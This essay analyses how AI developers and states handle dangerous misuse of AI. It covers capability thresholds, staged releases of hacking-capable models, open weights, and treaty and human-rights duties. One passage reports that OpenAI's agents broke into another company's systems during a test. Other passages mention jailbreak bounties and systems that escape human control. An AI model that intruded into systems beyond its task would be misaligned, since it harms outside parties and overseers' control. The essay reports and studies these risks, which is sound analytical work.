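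Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic then applies its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and measures against theft of the model's weights.

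The second threshold covers new weapons with effects that could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists. For such models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of requests, and advice to policymakers on detecting these threats. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to steal it, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

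OpenAI's thresholds for hacking are "High" and "Critical". A model counts as High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can do either of the following:

1. Find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
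2. Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, partly because it might do damage without any malicious user.

Thresholds are a crude substitute for the Learned Hand test. Risk rises gradually, so a model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, and it may be impossible to tell which side a model is on. Anthropic (2026) admitted this when it rewrote its policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards in such cases.

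A developer also has an incentive not to conclude that its model has crossed a threshold if that would require expensive safeguards or a pause. An outside body could decide instead. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, but for now companies mostly judge their own.

### The restricted releases of Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access.

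No formal threshold required this, because Anthropic's policy had none for hacking. Williams and Freund point out that the February rewrite had removed even the references to hacking. Anthropic relied on what Mythos Preview had done in a few weeks of use. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have since patched both flaws, which is better evidence of the model's ability than a benchmark score published by the company that sells it.

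On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the group. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, which made the underlying model broadly available but blocked hacking work that could help attackers as well as defenders. An American export-control order temporarily interrupted access to Mythos 5. In October, the original partners moved into the top tier of the verification programme. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists could use the newest version, while everyone else could use Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. Anthropic was therefore withholding only some of the model's capabilities rather than the model itself, and its precautions now depend much more on whether the safeguards work.

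OpenAI did apply a formal threshold to Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that it was. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently published flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts directed it at a well-defended browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer as soon as someone opened a web page.

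OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced hacking capabilities only to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI planned to extend these capabilities to Daybreak Blue users later and to give other customers a version with tighter safeguards. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

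Staged access has a fairness problem that refusals don't. A large bank in the first group can repair its systems months before a small rival that was left out, and an attacker will prefer the rival. Fixing widely used software helps both banks, but nobody else will find the flaws in the small bank's own code. A developer should therefore choose the first users by how many people they protect rather than how much they spend on its products, and it should publish its criteria. OpenAI's refusal to name its testers makes it hard to check whether it chose them this way.

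### The argument over open weights

A developer can release a withheld model later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. This is a reason to wait when the developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, because waiting will probably bring better evidence and the only loss is the model's benefits in the meantime. A jailbreak found after release is also a much smaller problem for a hosted model, because the developer can block it for all users at once.

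Open weights have substantial benefits, however. Researchers can look inside the model and test safeguards that its developer never tried. A hospital can check confidential software without sending it to another company. Small firms can build products without depending on a supplier that might raise its prices or become a competitor. No outsider can switch off a downloaded model, which is dangerous when a plotter has it but also means that defenders can rely on keeping it. The organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute would have kept a model that ran on their own machines.

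Supporters of open weights also do not trust a few companies and the governments that supervise them to decide who may use the best tools. The staged releases give some grounds for this distrust, because Anthropic's first partners were mostly very large American organisations and the US government helps to review new applicants for the top tier.

The benefits of open models don't make it reasonable to publish one that would greatly help someone trying to start a pandemic, because people can get most of those benefits from models that lack the most dangerous capabilities. So the case for closed weights is strong for a narrow class of models and weak for the rest. The difficult decisions are about hacking, because the dangerous capability and the useful one are largely the same.

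### What withholding buys

Open models have not been far behind. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that they took about three months on average to match the best closed models, and in December the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. These estimates rest largely on general benchmarks, which some developers train their models to do well on, so the gap in dangerous capabilities could be longer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI was faster, designating Astra as Critical less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though it also restricted access.

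Withholding a model therefore mostly delays misuse. The delay has some value even if nobody makes use of the extra time. In the earlier hypothetical example, at the higher probability, a new model causes ten extra deaths a year on average, so a six-month delay saves five lives, worth $50 million. A very useful model could easily bring its users more than that in benefits over six months, so withholding it entirely would be hard to justify by the delay alone. Staged access is better because it keeps many of the benefits to users and still delays most of the misuse.

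The delay is worth much more if people use it to make the eventual release less dangerous. If defenders permanently halved the risk, they would save another five lives in every later year. A developer that has a duty to withhold therefore also has a duty to help others prepare, because withholding achieves much less without that preparation.

In cybersecurity, preparation means finding flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers, fixing them and getting everyone to install the fixes. AI has made the first step far faster than the others. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but any left unfixed will still be there when attackers get a similar model. Hospitals and water companies are often slow to update their systems, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and later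 added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. These seem useful, though credits don't pay the volunteers who have to check the model's fixes. The number of fixes installed would be a better measure of success than the number of flaws found.

Biological threats take longer to defend against than hacking because people cannot be updated like software. Six months might be enough to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders or buy protective equipment, but not to prepare vaccines against diseases that don't exist yet. Most of this work also falls to states. A developer that withholds a biological capability should therefore tell governments what it has found and how long it expects the delay to last. It also has reason to withhold the capability for longer than it would a hacking tool.

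### When rivals will not hold back

If a developer holds a model back, a less careful company may still release a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 contains no such commitment.

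Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's old promise of strong protections had a footnote that let the company lower them if a rival was reaching the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts with weaker protections, which it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It still promises the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause.

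One view is that a developer's duty to hold back lapses when rivals will not comply, because the duty exists to protect people. If a pause would leave the public facing the same danger from a worse company, the developer's sacrifice would help nobody. On this view, it would be better to stay in the market, spend the revenue on safety and press for rules that apply to everyone. Williams and Freund are sympathetic to this argument, and think it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not have followed in practice.

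On the opposite view, a developer is responsible for what it supplies, whatever others supply. The replaceability objection did not excuse the polluters who poisoned Sally, and a company that releases a dangerous model because its rivals will do so is in much the same position. The developer is also a poor judge of whether a pause would help, because it profits from concluding that it must keep going. Finally, a pause can change what others do. Williams and Freund accept that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk and might have led to action on the collective problem, whereas reporting that the risk is too high and then releasing the model will not get the same reaction.

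Anthropic gave people the impression that its commitment to pause was binding, and some may have worked for or supported the company for that reason. Even if a duty to pause depends on what rivals do, a promise to pause can create a further duty to the people who relied on it. The footnote weakens their complaint but doesn't remove it, because few people would expect a footnote to undo the main commitment.

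Developers can pause training for a short time without waiting for their rivals to agree. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August. This does not show that a developer could sustain the open-ended pause that Anthropic was worried about, which would be a much bigger sacrifice than a few weeks.

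The two answers seem right about different duties. The duty not to give serious help with mass killing does not lapse, because refusing such requests is a small sacrifice and a plotter's other options do not make it acceptable to help him. Anthropic's unconditional promise about chemical and biological weapons is consistent with this. A duty to stop developing better models depends more on what others do, because stopping is a much larger sacrifice and its benefit can disappear if nobody follows. But a developer that relies on this excuse must work to create the conditions under which the duty would apply again. If every developer would hold back as long as the others did, they mainly need a way to check on each other, but if some would continue regardless, only enforceable rules will work. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation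 than it has.

### When the dangerous user may be a government

Vetting works best when the developer can trust the authorities more than the applicants. In early 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with the US government over Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

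On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* describes the designation as an attempt to stop government contractors from using Claude. Anthropic sued in March, claiming that the government was punishing it for speech that the First Amendment protects. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports the Pentagon's reply that Trump's and Hegseth's online posts had no legal force and so could not have caused irreparable harm.

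On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks the government's actions until the court decides the case. In her view, the record strongly suggested that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the real motive was "unlawful retaliation" (Breaking Defense, 2026). She also found that Anthropic had received no notice or opportunity to respond. The order did not require the department to use Anthropic's products, and left it free to switch to other suppliers as long as it followed the law (Lin, 2026). A parallel case was continuing in Washington, D.C.

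The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, Congress passes the laws that limit the armed forces, and courts enforce those laws, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A company that makes aircraft does not choose the targets. A commander also needs to know that a tool won't stop working in the middle of an operation because its supplier decides the operation breaks its terms.

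Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to fire weapons without a person in control, and a manufacturer is well placed to know that. It also argued that the law did not yet adequately cover AI surveillance. The American government can legally buy a lot of data about its citizens, and a model could combine it into profiles of almost everyone. A use can therefore be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered it.

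The argument from harm applies to governments too, and some of the worst misuse of AI could come from states. Mass surveillance is not in itself dangerous misuse as defined here, but it could help a government find and kill its opponents. A developer is less likely to notice misuse on a classified network, so it has more reason to agree on limits beforehand. But a government that answers to voters and courts deserves more trust than a dictatorship or an anonymous customer.

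The democratic argument gives the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else or ask Congress for a new law, but it does not justify punishing a company for refusing to sell on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's case would be weaker if it were the only possible supplier, because its refusal would amount to a veto over national policy. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic was deciding only what it would take part in.

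The dispute also shows a weakness in staged access. Anthropic is more cautious about giving its hacking tools to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, yet it and the US government jointly review new applicants for the highest tier. OpenAI made the US government one of Astra's first testers. A government with that much influence over who gets access is unlikely to exclude itself, so limits on its own use have to come from contracts, courts and legislatures.

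## What international law requires of states

A plotter in one country may use a model hosted in a second to attack a third, but no treaty deals specifically with dangerous misuse of AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the technology, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general terms. States' duties to each other therefore come mainly from older rules, which courts developed in cases about air pollution, naval mines and genocide.

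### Due diligence

A state is not automatically responsible for what private people do. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), a private group's acts count as the state's own if the group depends completely on the state, or if the state directed or effectively controlled the operation. Commercial AI developers don't normally meet either test, and neither do most people plotting to misuse AI. But a state can still be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm. It must exercise due diligence by using the means reasonably available to it, and courts don't hold it responsible merely because the harm occurred.

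The *Trail Smelter* arbitration was about a private company in Canada whose fumes damaged farms and forests in the United States. InforMEA, an online collection of environmental law, reports that the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage over the previous few years. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to make sure the damage stopped, though the smelter could keep running under controls. The case shows that a state may have to restrain a private business to protect people abroad. However, the smelter did damage through its normal operation, while the harm considered here occurs only when somebody misuses an AI model.

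*Corfu Channel* is more like misuse, because someone had created the danger on purpose. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 officers and sailors died. Britain claimed that Albania had arranged for Yugoslav ships to lay the mines but could not prove it, and the International Court of Justice never established who laid them. The court's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But a victim state can rarely gather direct evidence inside another state's borders, so the judges let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence if it left no reasonable doubt.

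The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield, because it watched the channel closely, the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. Experts appointed by the court went to the coast on a moonless night and could see and hear an unlit ship from one of the lookout posts. Albania had almost two hours to warn the British ships after its lookouts reported them, but it did nothing. The court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016). A state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states, and it must warn those in danger.

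If a developer tells its government that a user is about to poison a reservoir abroad, the government is in much the same position as Albania in the Corfu Channel case and has to warn the other country. The rule's requirements are less clear when a government knows only that a model could help someone do this, because Albania knew about a particular minefield and this government does not know about any particular act.

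*Bosnia v. Serbia* is more helpful about uncertain dangers. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. The court did not find that Serbia had planned the killings or knowingly helped, but it held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice (2007) made that duty depend on two things:

1. **Capacity to influence:** how far the state can affect what the likely perpetrators do, given its distance from the events, its links with them and the limits that international law places on its actions.
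2. **Knowledge:** whether the state has learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. It does not have to be certain.

Serbia had closer political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces than any other state did. Its leaders could hardly have been unaware of the risk once those forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica, and Serbia could not show that it had done anything to prevent the massacre. It could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. By the same reasoning, a state that hosts an AI developer could not excuse inaction by arguing that plotters would get the same help from another country's models. However, the court awarded Bosnia no compensation for the failure to prevent the genocide, because nobody had shown that Serbia could have stopped it.

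A state usually has more influence over a developer on its territory than Serbia had over the Bosnian Serb army, because it can pass a law. But it may be able to influence a plotter abroad only through the developer. A court would therefore have to accept that influence over a supplier counts, which seems reasonable if cutting off the supply would hinder the crime.

The judgment has limits. The court declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from violating international law. Genocide also requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, so a plotter who just wants to kill as many people as possible is not committing it. And although the duty to act arises earlier, a state breaches it only if genocide actually occurs. A government that ignored clear warnings would therefore not be in breach if someone else stopped the plot.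 Some legal scholars object that this makes little sense for a duty to make an effort, and they seem to be right.

### The right to life

Human rights treaties forbid states to kill people arbitrarily, which is a negative duty. Courts have also derived positive duties to protect people from others. The leading case in Europe is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and eventually killed two people, including the pupil's father. The family argued that the police had received enough warnings to stop him. Under the European Court of Human Rights' test, a state breaches the right to life if both of these are true:

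1. The authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified people from someone's criminal acts.
2. They failed to take measures within their powers that could reasonably have been expected to avoid the risk.

The family lost on this point because the court did not think the police should have known that the risk was real and immediate. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) cites *Osman* in arguing that people have a right to state protection from catastrophic harm caused by AI. On its own, the case gives this argument little support, because its test is strict in much the same ways as the American duty to warn in *Tarasoff*, and the future victims of a biological attack are usually neither identified nor in immediate danger.

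Later cases go further. In 2017 the court found that Russia had failed to protect the victims of the Beslan school siege, in which more than 330 people died, even though officials could not have known which children would be in danger. They had received information about a planned attack in the area around the start of the school year but had done too little in response. *Kotilainen v. Finland* (2020) concerned a student who killed ten people at his college. The day before, police had interviewed him about videos of shooting he had posted online, and had let him keep his pistol. The court accepted that the police had no reason to expect an imminent attack, but held that Finland had breached the right to life because they should have taken the gun as a precaution.

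A state can also breach the right to life by tolerating a dangerous activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that the European Court has applied the right to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. In the first case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane from a rubbish tip in Istanbul exploded and killed 39 people, roughly two years after experts had warned the authorities. States must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of such activities and make those in charge take practical precautions. The comparison with AI isn't perfect, because no criminal set off the methane. But the Finnish case did involve a criminal, and the state's duty there did not depend on the police foreseeing his attack. Together, these cases support a duty to control a model that officials know to be dangerous.

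The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets the right similarly. In a 2019 comment, it said that states should act on reasonably foreseeable threats to life and that a state may violate the right even if nobody dies. The comment is not binding, but under this interpretation a government could be in breach before any attack, which is not possible under *Bosnia v. Serbia*.

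How much a state owes people abroad is disputed. Druzin and his co-authors think the duty clearly covers threats that start in one state and kill people in another. They rely heavily on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, under which states can be responsible for significant environmental damage to people outside their territory. The Human Rights Committee also extends the duty to people abroad when the effect on their lives is direct and reasonably foreseeable.

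It is unclear how far states' human rights duties extend to people abroad. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over climate change. It held that these countries had no jurisdiction over them, partly because otherwise states would owe duties to people practically anywhere in the world. The same objection applies to duties over an AI model with users in every country. The United States, where most leading developers are based, has long denied that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies outside its territory, and it has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights.

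### Treaties on biological and chemical weapons

States have more specific duties to keep biological and chemical weapons out of private hands. These come from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and Resolution 1540, which the United Nations Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004 and which binds all UN members. The drafters were not thinking of language models, so we have to check whether each clause applies to them.

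| Clause | What the state must do | Does it cover help from a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | Never develop or acquire biological weapons | Only if the state uses the model for its own weapons |
| Article III | Not transfer biological weapons or equipment to anyone, or help other states or international organisations to get them | Doubtful, because advice is not a weapon and the words about help do not mention private people |
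| Article IV | Take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons in places under its jurisdiction or control | Yes, if restricting the model is necessary to stop a plotter there |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | Not assist anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty forbids | Yes, if the state itself knowingly provides the help |
| Article VII | Prohibit people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids states to do | Yes, if a developer knowingly helps; doubtful if its filters fail |
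| Resolution 1540, paragraph 1 | Give no support to private actors who are trying to get such weapons | Probably not, if the state has merely failed to regulate a developer |
| Paragraph 2 | Enforce laws against private actors who make such weapons or assist in making them | Yes, if the developer knows what it is helping with |
| Paragraph 3 | Establish controls to prevent the spread of such weapons, including controls on related materials and technology | Possibly, if the model provides technology on a control list |

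Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention does not seem to cover an AI model that coaches a lone plotter, which is where AI might make the most difference. Its ban on transfers covers any recipient but only physical things, while its ban on assistance covers advice but names only states and international organisations. The treaty's members have agreed at review conferences that the article covers all recipients, including those below the level of the state, but the ban on transfers still applies only to physical things. Article IV is more promising because it requires states to prevent the making of weapons as well as to prohibit it. However, it applies only to places under the state's own jurisdiction or control, so it may not cover a plotter abroad.

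The Chemical Weapons Convention is broader than the Biological Weapons Convention because it bans assisting "anyone" "in any way". Both treaties cover toxins, so the chemical treaty requires a state to prohibit developers from knowingly helping someone make ricin, even if the biological treaty is unclear about it. Resolution 1540 fills much of the remaining gap by requiring a state's laws against assistance to cover developers on its territory, wherever the plotter lives.

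The main difficulty in treating a developer as an accomplice is that complicity normally requires some awareness of the crime, and a developer whose model answers a plotter usually does not know about him. The case would be much easier to make if staff had warned the developer about a particular user and it kept answering him. For ordinary failures of safeguards, states would have to rely on the broader duties to prevent weapons from being made and to control their spread.

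Resolution 1540's definition of related materials includes technology covered by national control lists or international arrangements. Such lists often include technical information needed to make controlled equipment, but they generally exempt information that is already public. A model could therefore substantially help someone develop a weapon by combining public facts, without providing any controlled technology. States could amend their lists, but the resolution does not clearly require them to. An overly broad restriction might also conflict with Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which protects the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

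None of these instruments covers an ordinary cyberattack on a hospital or a power grid. UN members have agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with computers, but they describe this as a voluntary norm. Some governments think *Corfu Channel* already makes it binding, but others doubt that.

### Whether precaution obliges states to regulate AI

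Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They are mainly concerned with very advanced systems that escape human control. In outline, the argument is:

1. International law requires states to take precautions against threats of serious or irreversible harm, even when the science is uncertain.
2. AI poses a threat of extinction, though experts disagree about how likely it is.
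3. The right to life requires states to protect people from such threats, including threats created by private companies.
4. So states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Many environmental treaties contain a similar provision. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the principle part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice linked precaution to the due diligence that states owe in protecting the environment.

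The precautionary principle has a weaker status outside environmental law. Druzin and his co-authors cite a 2006 panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. They answer that states have extended the principle to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and that it was always meant to protect people. This shows that states can apply it to new dangers, but not that they have done so for AI. A customary rule exists only if states follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to, and there is little sign of this with extinction risk.

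It is also disputed whether precaution *requires* states to act or merely *permits* them to. Even permission would help a state that restricted a dangerous model if another state complained about lost trade. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, WTO judges held that a government protecting public health may in good faith rely on a respected minority of scientists, and the restricting state could defend itself in the same way.

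Another problem is how much evidence is needed. The article emphasises that the risk of extinction is generally agreed to be above zero, but so is the risk from almost any new technology. The law-of-the-sea judges asked whether there were "plausible indications of potential risks", which is a better test. The article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such opinions may count as plausible indications, and a low threshold makes sense when the harm would be so great. But the opinions are mostly about systems that nobody had built, so it is harder to show that extinction is reasonably foreseeable, as the Human Rights Committee's standard would require.

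Precautions can themselves be dangerous, for example if they delay a vaccine, so a principle that forbids every serious risk would also forbid some precautions. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for this criticism, still accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments choose the cheapest effective measures. His position supports testing and supervising the most capable models more clearly than it supports stopping their development.

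The article's argument about extinction works better for misuse. Researchers can test whether a model helps people plan a biological attack, but nobody can run a similar experiment on extinction. The right to life also already covers crimes by private people and dangerous activities. If a government's own experts have found that a model gives attackers serious help, the threat is reasonably foreseeable, and the state has a duty to act even without the precautionary principle. Precaution would matter more if the evidence were ambiguous, as it was after Active Site's laboratory trial. However, most misuse would kill far fewer people than extinction would, so it cannot justify equally expensive measures.

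Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open what the duty requires, because the paper deliberately does not specify what form regulation should take. A state could accept the conclusion and pass a fairly weak law, and the dispute would then be about whether that law protected people effectively.

### A state that hosts a dangerous model

Suppose that a state has joined the biological and chemical weapons treaties and the covenant on civil and political rights. A developer on its territory sells access to a model, and the state's own AI institute reports that the model gives beginners serious uplift towards a biological weapon. Nobody knows of a plot. The institute is part of the government, so the state cannot claim ignorance, and it has the power to regulate the developer. On the most plausible reading of the law, it must do the following:

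1. **Punish weapons-making and assistance.** The state needs criminal laws against making biological weapons and knowingly helping others to make them. Resolution 1540 required these even before the report.
2. **Keep assessing the danger.** It should find out whether the developer's safeguards work and repeat the tests when the model changes.
3. **Put the model under effective control.** Filing the report away would be much like ignoring the experts who warned about the rubbish tip in Istanbul. This duty is fairly clear towards people in the state's own territory and more doubtful towards people abroad.
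4. **Warn other states about specific plots.** If the state learns that someone is using the model to prepare an attack abroad, *Corfu Channel* requires it to alert the target.

The state must also act in time. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the state will have little capacity to influence users afterwards, so it has to decide before publication.

The state may choose how to control the model. It could require better filters, restrict the dangerous capability to vetted laboratories or license the developer. It could probably begin with voluntary commitments if it checked that the developer kept them and intervened if the developer did not. International law does not set a maximum acceptable probability of an attack, and courts leave governments considerable freedom to weigh the danger against the model's benefits. A state that takes reasonable measures has not breached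 its duty if an attack happens anyway.

Hardly anyone could bring a claim before an attack. Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a member can complain to the Security Council about another member's breach, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia complained about the United States in 2022, but only Russia and China voted to investigate. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 cannot impose sanctions.

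After an attack, victims in the host state could sue it in its own courts. If they lost, they could go to the European Court of Human Rights if the state was bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, or to the Human Rights Committee if the state had accepted individual complaints. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has accepted complaints to the committee. Victims abroad would also have to show that the relevant treaty protected them, which would be especially hard in the European Court. Victims could not bring claims against the developer before either body, because human rights treaties impose duties on states, not companies.

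A state whose people had died could bring a case in the International Court of Justice only if the host state had accepted the court's jurisdiction, either generally or in a treaty that covered the dispute. The Biological Weapons Convention does not give the court jurisdiction. The United Kingdom has generally accepted the court's jurisdiction, with exceptions. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s and China has none in force, so the two countries with the most advanced AI industries are among the hardest to take to court. The responsibility to protect, a political commitment that UN members made in 2005, does not let victims bring a case.

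## Whether humanitarian duties between states extend to AI misuse

The responsibility to protect may give governments a reason to act, though it gives victims no claim in court. UN members accepted this responsibility in 2005, about a decade after they failed to stop the mass killings in Rwanda and Srebrenica. It is unclear whether the commitment, or the moral reasoning behind it, also covers people abroad endangered by AI misuse.

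### Three kinds of norm

A prohibitive norm forbids states from doing something. For example, a state complies with the ban on chemical weapons by not making or using them. A permissive norm allows states to do something without requiring it. When NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 to stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo, some defenders of the bombing claimed a right to intervene. Such a right would have allowed other countries to stay out. A prescriptive norm requires states to do something, such as protect people from mass killing.

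A breach of a duty to protect is harder to identify than a breach of the ban on chemical weapons, which inspectors can establish by finding a stock of nerve gas. Jennifer Welsh (2016), in *The Responsibility to Protect after Libya & Syria*, explains that such a duty sets an outcome and leaves open the means. States may have used other means when they did not intervene militarily, though critics often treat the lack of intervention as proof that the commitment is weak. After a massacre in Guinea in September 2009, outside governments and organisations used diplomacy, arms embargoes, travel bans and threats of prosecution. Welsh, a former UN adviser on the subject, thinks these helped to prevent further atrocities.

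It is equally hard to show that a state has complied. A government that issues a statement of concern has done something, and it can always claim, sometimes sincerely, that doing more would have failed. In 2004 and 2005, for example, Western states decided that they could not successfully fight the militias in Darfur, partly because their forces were busy in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Welsh's solution is a minimum "duty of conduct" that requires states to identify when atrocities are happening or about to happen, and to deliberate about how to respond. A state can clearly breach this duty. In 1994 American officials avoided calling the killings in Rwanda genocide, partly because they feared the word would commit them to act. But the standard is low, since a government could meet it by deliberating for months and then doing nothing. If states adopted the same minimum for AI, they would have to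 investigate a credible warning about a dangerous model, but they wouldn't have to stop anyone from using it.

### What states agreed in 2005

The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* reproduces the two paragraphs of the 2005 World Summit Outcome Document that contain the commitment. In paragraph 138, each state accepts a responsibility to protect its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, which includes preventing these crimes and their incitement. "Populations" covers foreigners living in the country as well as its citizens.

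Under paragraph 139, other states, acting through the UN, have a responsibility to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means to help protect those populations. If peaceful means are inadequate and the national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect people, states say they are prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis".

States accepted a responsibility to use peaceful means, but they used weaker wording for force, declaring only that they were prepared to use it. The norm therefore prescribes diplomacy but comes close to merely permitting military action. It is also a political norm. As Welsh points out, it created no legal obligations beyond those that already existed, such as the duty to prevent genocide.

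### The argument for extending the commitment to AI

An argument for applying the same commitment to AI might run as follows:

1. When a state cannot or will not protect people from mass killing, other states should help to protect them.
2. Misuse of AI could cause killing on the same scale as the four crimes.
3. Some states will manifestly fail to protect people from it.
4. So other states should accept a responsibility to protect people from such misuse.

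The premise about helping is attractive as a moral claim, but states have accepted it only for the four crimes, not for every event that kills many people. The international commission that developed the idea in 2001 wanted it to cover large-scale loss of life, including deaths caused by a state's neglect. That would have covered much AI misuse. The 2005 summit limited it to the four crimes. Three years later, Myanmar's military rulers obstructed foreign aid after a cyclone that killed more than 100,000 people. France's foreign minister suggested invoking the responsibility to protect, but other governments would not agree.

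A supporter of the extension can reply that misuse is more like a massacre than a cyclone, because somebody intends the deaths. This is a good reason to treat a plotter's attack like the four crimes, but a weaker one for including a government that carelessly lets a developer publish a dangerous model, because that government doesn't intend anyone to die.

The premise about scale is a prediction, since no public trial has shown that a model greatly helps beginners with the laboratory work needed for a biological attack. But the 2005 commitment includes prevention, so states could act before a model had helped to kill people.

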